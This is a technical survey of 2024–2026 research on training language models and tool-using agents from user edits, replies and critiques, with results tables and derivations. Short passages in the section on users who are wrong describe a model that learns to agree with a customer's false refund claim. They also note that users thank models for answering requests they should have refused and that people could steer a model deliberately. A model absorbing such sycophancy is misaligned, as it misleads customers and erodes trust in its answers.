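Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, studied writing assistants whose users correct each draft before using it. Their method, CIPHER, learns from these edits without changing the model's parameters. After each substantial edit, a language model writes a short guess at the preference behind it, such as "bullet points, brief". When a similar document comes up, CIPHER adds the guesses from the closest past documents to the prompt. In tests where GPT-4 played the user, this reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, measured in tokens added, deleted or replaced. In a check with three human users, CIPHER's summaries needed about twice as much editing as those from a model that was told the preferences.

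Two of the same researchers, Misra and Pacchiano, later studied fine-tuning on edits. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (January 2026), they and their colleagues pointed out that one log entry, with a request $x$, a draft $y$ and the user's version $y'$, supports three kinds of training. Developers can use $y'$ as a target for supervised fine-tuning, or train on the preference for $y'$ over $y$. They can also train a model to predict the number of changed tokens and use reinforcement learning to reduce it.

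The cost measures the user's effort, which may have little to do with how serious the error was. An airline employee who changes "€400" to "€300" in a draft email makes a smaller edit than one who rewords the greeting. The theory also works with other measures of distance between texts, so developers could choose one that gives more weight to numbers.

Which kind of training is best depends partly on how thoroughly users edit. Let $\gamma$ be the lowest probability, over all possible drafts, that a single edit produces the ideal response. Misra and colleagues prove that

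$$\|q \circ \pi - \pi^*\| \le (1 - \gamma)\,\|\pi - \pi^*\|$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's distribution over drafts, $q \circ \pi$ is the distribution after users have edited them, $\pi^*$ is the ideal distribution, and the bars measure the distance between two distributions. Editing closes at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the gap between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, so if $\gamma$ is 0.1, as much as 90% of the gap may remain. Supervised fine-tuning imitates the edited versions, so the remaining gap persists however many edits are collected. The theory therefore favours supervised fine-tuning when users fix nearly everything.

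A preference pair requires only that the edit improved the response. The guarantee for preference training doesn't depend on $\gamma$, so preference training is the better choice when users fix one or two things and leave the rest. However, it needs logs that cover the kinds of output the trained model might produce. Training on the cost is most efficient when the cost is easy to predict and the original model already produces good responses fairly often. The guarantees for the first two methods also assume that users tend to edit towards the ideal response.

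Misra and colleagues tested the first two methods and left out the third because it was hard to implement. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote the drafts, and Qwen3-32B simulated the user, using a hidden list of style preferences for each type of document. A "strong" user applied the whole list in every edit, while a "weak" user applied a random part of it. The logs contained 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user.

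The test user was always strong, so training on the weak user's logs already meant testing with a different user. In a further test, a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, played the test user. The table shows that test's results as the number of changed tokens divided by the length of the draft, where lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, strong user's logs | Summaries, weak user's logs | Emails, strong user's logs | Emails, weak user's logs |
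|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Edits as targets | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Edits as preference pairs | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Both losses combined | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Choosing among the three trained models during use | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

As the theory predicts, supervised fine-tuning suffered when the logs came from a weak user, especially on summaries. On emails, preference training did equally well with the weak user's logs and the strong user's. On summaries, it did no better than supervised fine-tuning with the weak user's logs, and it did worse than no training with the strong user's logs. One likely cause is that models trained this way tended to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit, and the researchers had to trim their outputs.

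Combining the two losses gave the lowest cost in three of the four columns. The algorithm in the last row tracks how much users edit each trained model's drafts and increasingly picks the model whose drafts need the least editing. Its cost was close to the lowest in every column, though never the lowest itself.

The gains were almost the same when the user model changed. On summaries with the strong user's logs, the combined loss reduced the cost by 78% with either test user. However, the test involved no real users, and both models worked from the same lists of preferences and edited the same types of document. It therefore covers a change in how users edit, but provides little evidence about users who want something different.

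### How a reply changes each token

Many users reply instead of editing. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." A competent model can work out from this reply that everything after "YES" should be cut, even though the reply doesn't mark the faulty words.

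Their method, published in March 2026, builds on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the self-teacher method that Hübotter and colleagues introduced that January. The self-teacher receives the user's next message, $o$, instead of error messages from programs, with an instruction to treat that message as guidance for answering the original request.

Let $p_i = \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$ be the probability that the model gave to token $y_i$ of its answer, and let $q_i$ be the probability of the same token once $o$ is in the prompt. The method compares the two:

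$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose the model gave "YES" a probability of 0.90 without the reply and 0.95 with it. Then $A_i$ is only about $+0.05$. If the comma's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.02, its $A_i$ is about $-3.6$, so almost all of the penalty applies to the comma, where the model kept writing instead of stopping.

The training update follows from asking the model without the reply to match the model with it. At one position, let $p_\theta(v)$ be the probability of token $v$ without the reply and $q(v)$ the probability with it. Training reduces the KL divergence $\sum_v p_\theta(v) \log \frac{p_\theta(v)}{q(v)}$ and treats $q$ as fixed. By the product rule, the gradient is

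$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL} = \sum_v \nabla_\theta p_\theta(v)\, \log \frac{p_\theta(v)}{q(v)} + \sum_v \nabla_\theta p_\theta(v)$$

The last sum is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. Since $\nabla_\theta p_\theta(v) = p_\theta(v) \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(v)$, this leaves

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL} = -\sum_v p_\theta(v)\, A(v)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(v), \qquad A(v) = \log \frac{q(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

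This is an average over the tokens that the model might write at that position, so the token it did write gives an unbiased estimate. Moving against the gradient with a step size of $\eta$ gives the update for the whole answer:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_i A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

GRPO's basic update has the same form, except that it gives every token of an answer the same advantage. With a separate advantage $A_i$ for each token, the comma becomes much less likely while "YES" stays about as likely as before. Once the model's predictions without the reply match those with it, every $A_i$ is zero and learning stops.

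The method needs no separate reward model, but it depends on how well the model uses feedback in its prompt. In Hübotter and colleagues' coding experiments, SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with GRPO. The self-teacher also has to change slowly. When it changed in step with the student, training eventually broke down and accuracy peaked at 36.1%, compared with 50.6% when the researchers kept the self-teacher close to its starting point.

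### Training on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on WildFeedback, a selection of ChatGPT conversations in which users showed signs of giving feedback. About 14,000 of these conversations contained at least one follow-up message, which gave around 50,000 combinations of request, answer and reply. Users wrote the replies during ordinary use, and nobody wrote criteria or revisions. The training signal was the token-by-token comparison.

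GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not the models being trained, wrote the answers in these logs. The single-token estimate above is unbiased only for text written by the model being trained, so the update here is approximate. The table shows scores before and after training for two of the four models.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after WildFeedback | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after WildFeedback | Qwen3-8B, after random conversations |
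|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Most of the gains are small. Qwen3-8B's improvement on IFEval, for example, is about six more correct prompts out of 541. The two other models, both versions of Olmo3-7B, gained 0.9 and 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and less than half a point on IFEval. Qwen3-4B's 8-point rise on AlpacaEval is the clear exception, but its score on hard prompts, which are mostly about maths and code, fell by 1.2 points.

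The tests for side effects are more reassuring, because SDPO hardly changed any model's score on MMLU-Pro, which covers knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. By contrast, ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the logged answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9 and its MMLU-Pro score from 58.1 to 51.2. The improvement with SDPO therefore can't have come from imitating the older models' answers.

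The last column of the table shows the results of training on random conversations, not selected for feedback. This helped slightly with general requests and instructions, but the score on hard prompts fell. Part of the reason may be that irrelevant replies have little effect. When a user asks for an email and then asks "What is 27*4?", knowing the second question barely changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so every $A_i$ is close to zero.

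The benchmarks contain new requests, but WildFeedback already covers many kinds of everyday requests, so AlpacaEval and IFEval are closer to tests of new tasks than of new domains. None of the benchmarks involves an agent.

The researchers also tested whether a model could learn one person's preferences. Qwen3-4B summarised Reddit posts for a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. Its summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 replies, and more than 95% after 200. Learning from replies worked at least as well as describing the user's preferences in the prompt. When the user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 replies, the model adapted. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

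These results probably overstate how fast the method would adapt to a real person. In the Reddit experiment, the same model played the user and judged the summaries, so the feedback and the scores were based on the same interpretation of "casual". Real users are also less likely to comment on every answer.

### Behavioural criteria for coding agents

Learning from a reply to an agent is harder, because the fault could lie in any of dozens of steps. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) has agents write hints about their own trajectories and reports that about a third of the hints were wrong or empty. The method works best for errors that are obvious afterwards, such as a malformed tool call.

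In March 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, took a different approach and extracted criteria from the logs of OpenHands, a coding agent. They cut 38,241 conversations into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declared itself finished. They then defined 24 features of a segment, called Critic Rubrics:

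- Thirteen describe faults in the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the user, skipping tests or taking risky actions without permission.
- Nine describe the user's next message, including its overall sentiment and whether it corrects the agent or asks for changes to be undone.
- Two cover technical failures, such as network problems.

OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 compared successful and unsuccessful work to suggest features, which human experts merged and refined. Then o3 labelled every segment. The data came from users, but nobody wrote revisions.

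The labels don't show whether the work was any good, so Wang and colleagues used "code survival", the share of the lines an agent wrote that were still there when the project accepted the change. If an agent writes 100 lines and the user rewrites 40 of them before that point, survival is 0.6. This measures quality using edits that users make without comment, but the researchers could calculate it for only 4% of segments. They trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to predict both survival and the 24 features, so that it could also learn from segments with no known outcome.

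The researchers tested the critic on held-out segments from real use and on SWE-bench, a set of software bugs with automatic tests. The column for real use shows how often the critic ranked a segment whose code survived above one whose code didn't, where 0.50 is chance. On SWE-bench, the critic picked one of several attempts at the same bug, and the last two columns show its gain over a random pick. These figures include only bugs that some attempts fixed and others didn't.

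| Critic's training | Real use | Best of 8, two models' attempts | Best of 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Best of 4, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks only | 0.45 | 45.6% | +3.9 | −8.8 |
| Real use added, survival only | 0.65 | 63.6% | +7.0 | −8.1 |
| Real use added, survival and features | 0.69 | 73.8% | +3.9 | +2.6 |
| Random pick | 0.50 | 57.9% | 0 | 0 |

A critic trained only on benchmark tasks was useless for real work, where success depends on doing what the user wanted as well as passing tests. Adding the 24 features raised the best-of-eight score by 10 points. The critic with these features was the only one of the three that helped with both models.

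The gain of 15.9 points over a random pick is hard to interpret, though, because it comes from a pool that mixes four attempts by each of the two Claude models. When the critic chose among only one model's attempts, the gains were just 3.9 and 2.6 points. In the mixed pool, a critic can also score higher by recognising the stronger model's work, which may account for much of the difference.

The critic can also save computation by accepting the first attempt that scores above a threshold. This took 1.35 attempts on average instead of eight and had a solve rate 17.7 points higher than a random pick. The critic trained without the features gained slightly more, 19.1 points, but took 1.76 attempts.

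The critic was less impressive as a filter for training data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter coding model on segments chosen in different ways, then tested it on 500 SWE-bench tasks. It solved 233 before training, 231 after training on random segments, and 239 after training on segments the critic rated highly, a gain of six that could easily be chance. Training on segments whose code had survived in full raised the number to 252. Choosing segments by what users did with the code therefore worked better than choosing them by the critic's prediction, but data on what users did is rarely available.

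### Noisy feedback and judges that miss corrections

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, were more doubtful about learning from replies. They labeled the feedback in 109 conversations by hand and found it in more than half of users' later messages. When they prompted GPT-4o-mini to find the same feedback, it missed almost two-thirds of it, and about 39% of what it flagged was not feedback.

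A stronger model then rewrote answers that users had complained about, once using the complaint and once answering the original request from scratch. A reward model scored the version based on the complaint higher only 19% of the time. Training on such versions helped with the short questions of the MT-Bench benchmark but not with the longer ones of WildBench.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation was at fault. They planted errors in good answers, for instance by deleting the part of a database command that restricted it to inactive accounts. A small model fixed 43% of these errors when asked to improve the answer, and 78% when it also had feedback. A larger model fixed 86% without feedback and 96% with it. For the cases where only the version with feedback fixed the error, the researchers asked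 a strong judge model that hadn't seen the feedback to choose between the two versions. It picked the corrected version 81% of the time for the small model's answers, but only 55% for the larger model's.

The most valuable feedback concerns errors that a model can't find by itself, but a judge with similar abilities may not notice when a revision fixes them. A developer who uses such a judge to filter training data could throw away the best corrections.

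With real feedback, the judge did even worse, at 54% and 34%. Those figures are less reliable because another judge labelled which answers fixed the problem, and its labels agreed only weakly with a human check. Poor judging also can't explain all of Liu and colleagues' results. Even when their reward model was given the complaint, it scored the version based on the complaint higher only 48% of the time, so using the complaint was no better than starting again.

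Even accurate feedback may apply to only one person. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next person who asks for pasta may not want a vegan dish. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone making the same request. The rest could help personalise a model but would make a shared model over-generalise.

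### Silent dissatisfaction and users who are wrong

Many users never complain when a chatbot gets something wrong. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about how they respond to such mistakes for *Feedback by Design*. Most of the experienced users repeated or rephrased the request. Others started a new conversation, tried a different chatbot or fixed the output themselves. One explained, "It's faster to do it myself than to keep prompting". Some of the less experienced users didn't know they could give feedback.

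Methods that learn from edits count a draft as perfect if the assistant's log contains no edits to it. But the user may have corrected the draft in another program, or may not have checked it at all. One participant in Sharma and colleagues' study admitted to copying answers without thinking when short of time.

Detecting dissatisfaction from what users write next is also difficult. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers that disappointed them. The best detectors scored about 33% on a measure where guessing scores 17.8% and perfect detection scores 100%. In one conversation, the only sign of dissatisfaction was the word "SHORTER". Some detectors misclassified a change of subject as a complaint.

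Users can also be wrong, and self-distillation has no built-in check for this. Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which users' replies reflect how much they value an answer, and the model updates on those replies exactly as probability theory prescribes. Seeing the reply then changes the probability of a whole answer as follows:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x, o) = \frac{e^{r(x, y, o)}}{Z(x, y)}\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

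where $r$ is the value to the user and $Z$ is a normalising term. The researchers present this as a reason to trust the method, since it shows that training pursues what the user wants. But that isn't always what is true or safe. If a customer wrongly insists that a ticket is fully refundable, and the model tends to agree with customers, the copy that has read the complaint will give "€400" a higher probability. Training then teaches the model to offer €400 before anyone complains.

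Praise can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users thanked models for answering requests they should have refused. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that people could deliberately steer a model this way and suggest adding principles to the self-teacher's prompt to help it interpret feedback. For the airline agent, developers could also include the fare rules so the model can check the customer's claim before learning from it.

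## Training tool-using agents to explain their own mistakes

A customer who complains about a refund sees the result but not the steps that led to it, so the complaint rarely shows where the agent went wrong. In critique-augmented agentic fine-tuning (CAFT), a method from October 2026, a critic checks every step, and the agent then learns to explain and correct each of its mistakes. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) developed the method in *Beyond Corrected Actions* to find out whether an agent learns more from explanations than from corrected actions alone.

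The critic was a language model, Gemma 4 31B, which wrote all the critiques and corrections. It had information that the agent couldn't see, such as the reference actions for the task and the criteria for scoring it. The researchers wrote its instructions on what counts as an error, such as changing the wrong booking or skipping a check that the policy requires.

### How CAFT builds its training examples

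Let $h_t$ be everything the agent has seen and done before step $t$, and $a_t$ its action at that step, which is either a tool call or a message. If the critic judges the action wrong, it writes a one-sentence critique $c_t$ and a corrected action $\tilde{a}_t$. Each step becomes a training example with a context $q_t$ and a target text $y_t$:

$$(q_t, y_t) = \begin{cases} (h_t,\; a_t) & \text{if the action was right} \\ (h_t \circ a_t \circ \rho,\; c_t \circ \tilde{a}_t) & \text{if the action was wrong} \end{cases}$$

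The symbol $\circ$ joins texts, and $\rho$ is a fixed message that a coach has flagged the last action, with a request for an explanation and a better action. If the airline agent has just refunded €400, for example, the context contains the conversation, the refund and the coach's message. The target is a sentence such as "I refunded the full fare, but under the rules €100 is non-refundable", followed by the tool call that refunds €300.

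CAFT trains the agent on these targets with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The agent has no coach after training, so the training helps only if the agent makes better choices the first time. Earlier methods deleted the mistake and trained the agent to take the corrected action instead. CAFT keeps the mistake because the critique would make no sense without it.

In training, a right action counts only a tenth as much as a wrong one. Raising this weight to a half lowered the two tested agents' scores on customer service tasks by 7.2 and 5.6 percentage points, probably because the training then consisted mostly of repeating what the agent already did. Leaving out the right actions lowered one agent's score by 7.1 points.

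Zeng and colleagues also told the critic to pass a step when in doubt, and kept only steps that mattered for the task's outcome, because otherwise the critic flagged too much. Many errors in a long trajectory do no harm. In 50 failed trajectories examined for *TRAJDEBUG*, annotators found 331 errors that did not cause the failures, and the agents later repaired 62% of those errors.

### Critiques compared with corrections

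Zeng and colleagues trained four agents on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench and, separately, on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows the percentage of test tasks that each agent completed. All the trained versions used the same trajectories and critic judgements, and differed only in how they used the wrong steps.

| Environment | Agent | Before | Critiques and corrections (CAFT) | Critiques only | Corrections, mistake in view | Corrections, mistake deleted |
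|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline and retail | Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 46.6 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 35.9 |
| | Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 52.1 | 53.2 | 49.3 | 49.7 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.6 | 52.1 |
| WebShop | Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 55.9 | 54.6 |
| | Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 62.6 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 59.2 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 61.0 | 60.4 | 57.9 | 59.6 |
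| | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 58.9 | 54.8 | 37.1 | 31.6 |

Training on corrected actions with the mistake deleted raised success by 8.4 points on average, and CAFT added another 8.4. Much of CAFT's lead comes from one result, Nemotron's 27.3-point gain on WebShop. Without it, the average lead is 5.6 points.

Training on critiques alone beat training on corrections alone in all eight rows, by 5.0 points on average. This is surprising, because an agent trained only on critiques never practises the right action at the steps it got wrong. One reason may be that a good critique often implies the correction. For example, "I clicked Buy Now before selecting the requested color", from the critic's instructions, implies that the agent should have selected the color first. The critique also gives the reason for the correction, which the agent can apply to other tasks.

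The pattern is consistent, but the sizes of the differences are uncertain. The tests used only 60 service tasks and 100 shopping requests, with 16 attempts at each, so a difference of 2 or 3 points in one row could easily be chance. The published tests of different weights for right actions cover only CAFT. Training on corrections alone might do better with another weight, which could explain part of its gap with CAFT.

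Gemma 4 31B also played the customer in the service tasks and judged whether the agent had given the customer the required information. An agent trained on its critiques might therefore have learned to communicate in ways that suit this model. WebShop doesn't have this problem, because a purchase counts only if it meets every requirement in the request.

In another test, the critic replaced each action it judged wrong while the agent was working on the task. With this help, the untrained Gemma 4 E2B completed 66.7% of service tasks, up from 24.5%. Training with CAFT raised its score to 46.6% without live help, about half of that gain. Across the three smaller agents and both environments, CAFT achieved between a third and three-fifths of the gain from live correction. CAFT can't be expected to match live correction, since the live critic has access to the answers.

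The trained agents also needed fewer corrections per shopping task, an average of 3.1 compared with 5.3 for the untrained agents. But with the critic's help, they completed only 68% to 75% of these tasks, while the untrained agents completed 80% or 81%. Training seems to have removed many of the errors the critic detects but fewer of those it misses.

### What the critic needs to know

Zeng and colleagues repeated the service experiment with a critic that saw only the conversation, the policy and the list of tools, which is the same information the agent had. They also tried replacing the detailed instructions on what counts as an error with a minimal version.

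| Critic | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged information, detailed instructions | 46.6 | 52.1 | 60.3 |
| Privileged information, minimal instructions | 40.1 | 50.0 | 60.7 |
| No privileged information, detailed instructions | 34.2 | 44.7 | 57.7 |
| No privileged information, minimal instructions | 32.9 | 43.3 | 57.2 |

When the critic had no privileged information, success fell by 7.5 points on average. The trained agents were still 7.3 points better than before training, so about half of CAFT's gain remained. For the two Gemma agents, however, critiques from the uninformed critic worked less well than plain corrections from the informed one, so explaining the wrong fault is probably worse than giving no explanation.

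Finding the step that caused a failure is hard even for much stronger models. For *TRAJDEBUG*, annotators identified the earliest step responsible for the failure in 400 failed airline and retail trajectories. Given only the trajectory, GPT-5.4 chose the same step 41.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 45.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 52.5%. When the models also saw the correct outcome and what the agent had failed to do, the figures rose to 53.2%, 64.5% and 76.8%. These higher figures may be somewhat too high, because the annotators saw the models' answers before choosing.

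A critic can learn from privileged information and then work without it. In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had large models label each step of a retail agent's work, using reference actions where available, and trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the labels. These critics mistakenly flagged 15% to 18% of correct actions, while GPT-4.1, prompted to do the same job, flagged about two-thirds. When GPT-4.1 critiqued a 32-billion-parameter agent as it worked, the agent's average success rate fell from 31.7% to 22.8%.

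Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Lighthouse of Language*, found a similar advantage in three text environments. Their 8-billion-parameter critic learned from critiques written with access to a reference solution. It raised an agent's average score from 12.7 to 61.4, while GPT-4o as the critic raised it to 32.3. Unlike CAFT, this system needs its critic at every step when deployed.

Privileged information causes harm when it leaks into what the agent learns. In *Better than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) trained an agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household where it has to find and move objects. GPT-4o, which knew where every object was, corrected the agent's reasoning and actions. The researchers wrote five versions of GPT-4o's instructions, each encouraging it to use this knowledge more openly than the last. After one round of training, the agent's success rate was 73.1%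 with the most cautious version, 91% with the middle one and 5.2% with the most open one.

In one case, the agent was searching drawers for a phone, and GPT-4o had information that the phone was in desk 1. The useful correction was that phones are often on desks, so searching desks first is quicker. This advice also works in other houses. An agent trained on "the phone is in desk 1" learns to state locations it has no information about.

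Choudhury and Sodhi express this trade-off as a lower limit on how well the trained agent performs:

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{T} \;\ge\; \frac{J(\pi^E)}{T} - H(\pi^E)\,\big(\epsilon + \gamma\big)$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward over $T$ steps, $\pi$ is the best agent from any round of training, and $\pi^E$ is the privileged expert. $\epsilon$ measures how far the expert's actions are from those of the best agent without the hidden facts. $H$ reflects how much departing from the expert's actions lowers the reward, and $\gamma$ is a training error that should shrink with more rounds. Using more hidden facts improves the expert, which raises the first term, but it also increases $\epsilon$. Past some point, the loss from a larger $\epsilon$ exceeds the gain from a better expert.

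This may explain why results on privileged information look contradictory. *Beyond Corrected Actions* reports a clear benefit, but two papers on self-distillation are less positive. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review, reports that giving the teacher privileged information made models that reason at length up to 17% worse in relative terms, and that the risk grows the more the information presupposes the solution. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) reports that a Qwen model achieved much of its improvement even when the teacher saw no reference solution.

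CAFT's critic uses the hidden facts mainly to decide which steps were wrong. On WebShop, its instructions also forbade mentioning the target product and required it to justify each critique from what the agent could see on screen, which keeps $\epsilon$ small.

### Imitation, second rounds and reinforcement learning

A simpler way to use a strong model is to have it do the tasks and train the smaller agent on its trajectories. On the service tasks, this worked slightly better than CAFT for the two small Gemma agents, which scored 50.4% and 53.8%, compared with 46.6% and 52.1% under CAFT. It worked worse for Nemotron, which scored 53.3%, compared with 60.3% under CAFT. Training on an equal mix of the two kinds of data gave the Gemma agents their best results, 53.7% and 60.1%, but Nemotron scored 56.0%, below its result with CAFT alone.

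After imitation training, the three agents completed only 15% to 19% of WebShop tasks, fewer than before training, although the model they imitated completed 53.1%. They had learned to keep searching for products but not when to stop and buy one. With CAFT, the same agents completed 59% to 65% of tasks, more than their own critic. The critic could see the answer when it judged their actions, which is easier than choosing actions without it.

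Repeating CAFT with new critiques of the trained agents' mistakes gave mixed results. On WebShop, a second round raised all four agents' scores, by 5.3 points on average. On the service tasks, it raised the two small Gemma agents' scores by 1.6 and 3.1 points but lowered Nemotron's by 1.5 and Gemma 4 31B's by 4.0. Gemma 4 31B was both agent and critic, so by then it may have had little left to learn from its own critiques.

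Developers often use supervised fine-tuning to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues ran 300 steps of GRPO on the service tasks with Nemotron, starting separately from the untrained model, the imitation-trained model, and the CAFT model. The run from the imitation-trained model reached a higher reward on the training tasks than the run from the untrained model, but did no better on unseen tasks. The CAFT run finished about 5 points above both on unseen tasks, and matched the best result of the run from the untrained model after about 60 steps.

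The researchers suspect that imitation taught the model patterns specific to the training tasks, and that reinforcement learning then strengthened those patterns. This explanation fits the results, but they come from one small model on one set of tasks. Before reinforcement learning began, CAFT had a 12.5-point lead over the untrained model. That lead appears to have shrunk by more than half during reinforcement learning, so a model can probably learn some of the same lessons from reinforcement learning without critiques.

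### From retail to other kinds of service

All of CAFT's test tasks were unseen, but they came from the same environments as the training tasks. The service agents had trained on both airline and retail tasks, with the same policies and tools used in the tests. The shopping agents trained on 100 requests and were tested on 100 others, with the same 1,000 products. The paper reports no test in a new domain.

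Saeidi and colleagues provide a partial substitute. They trained agents on retail tasks only, then tested them on airline, telecom and telehealth service. Unlike CAFT, their method trained only a separate critic to write comments. The agent learned to take good actions in conversations that already contained a critic's comments. The averages below weight the three new domains equally.

| Agent | Retail, one attempt | New domains, one attempt | New domains, success in all of four attempts |
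|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 7.2% | 26.7% | 15.0% |
| 4B, trained on successes without critiques | 27.6% | 24.9% | 14.9% |
| 4B, trained with critiques | 26.1% | 26.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, with live critic | 28.3% | 28.5% | 15.6% |
| 8B, before training | 14.1% | 26.0% | 11.2% |
| 8B, trained on successes without critiques | 27.6% | 26.9% | 15.7% |
| 8B, trained with critiques | 30.0% | 25.9% | 15.7% |
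| The same, with live critic | 29.8% | 30.6% | 21.6% |

Training with critiques raised success on retail tasks by 16 to 19 points but did not raise average single-attempt success in the new domains. The smaller agent's airline score fell from 32.5% to 19.0%, while its telehealth score rose from 22.5% to 33.8%. Both agents became more consistent over repeated attempts in the new domains, but the larger one was no more consistent than an agent trained without critiques.

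Most of the improvement outside retail came from keeping the critic on. The critic had also trained only on retail tasks, so its ability to spot errors carried over better than the agent's ability to avoid them. The telecom test had only 18 tasks and the telehealth test 20, so these averages are rough. They don't show whether an agent that learns to write critiques would transfer better.

### Predicting feedback during reinforcement learning

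Song and colleagues had already combined critiques with reinforcement learning in February 2026, in a method called reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF). It has two versions. The first is the form of self-distillation that trains on revised attempts. In the second, called feedback modelling, the model also learns to predict the critique of its own attempt. Training then maximises

$$J(\pi_\theta) - \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}}$$

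where $J$ is the expected reward for a first attempt plus a revision, and $\alpha$ sets the importance of predicting critiques.

Song and colleagues' argument for why predicting criticism also improves the answers starts from how little a model learns when it rarely succeeds. Let $Z$ be the amount by which one attempt pushes the parameters in a given direction, and suppose attempts succeed with probability $\varepsilon$. If failures earn a reward of zero, they contribute nothing to $Z$, so both its average and its average square are proportional to $\varepsilon$. The ratio of signal to noise is then

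$$\frac{|\mathbb{E}[Z]|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Z^2]}} = \sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\frac{|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid \text{success}]|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Z^2 \mid \text{success}]}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

The number of attempts needed for a reliable update therefore grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 3.4% of puzzles about the shortest path through a grid, so it needs roughly 30 attempts even for a crude estimate. It solved 0.1% of the puzzles called Binary Matrix, so it needs about 1,000 attempts for those. With critiques, the model can learn something from every failed attempt.

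The second part of the argument is that even successful attempts tend to change the model's internal representations in only a few directions, while predicting critiques can change them in other directions the task also needs. Song and colleagues prove this for a simplified model with a fixed set of attempts, assuming that the critiques contain information about the neglected directions. They don't prove that these changes improve the answers, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from the experiments.

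The critiques came from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. For maths and logic, it was given the problem and the attempt but no reference solution, so its advantage came from ability rather than extra information. The table shows scores on the first attempt, without a critique. The puzzle and maths scores are percentages, and the writing scores are out of 10.

| Test | Before training | Reward only, one attempt | Reward only, with revision | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
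|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500, after training on DAPO problems | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath problems | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench stories | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
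| WritingBench, after training on stories | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The column with revision gives the fairest comparison for feedback modelling because its runs differ only in the extra loss, which added more than 50 points on two of the puzzles. On the path puzzles, a model trained on reward alone got stuck answering that no path existed. A critique could include a valid move that the model had overlooked.

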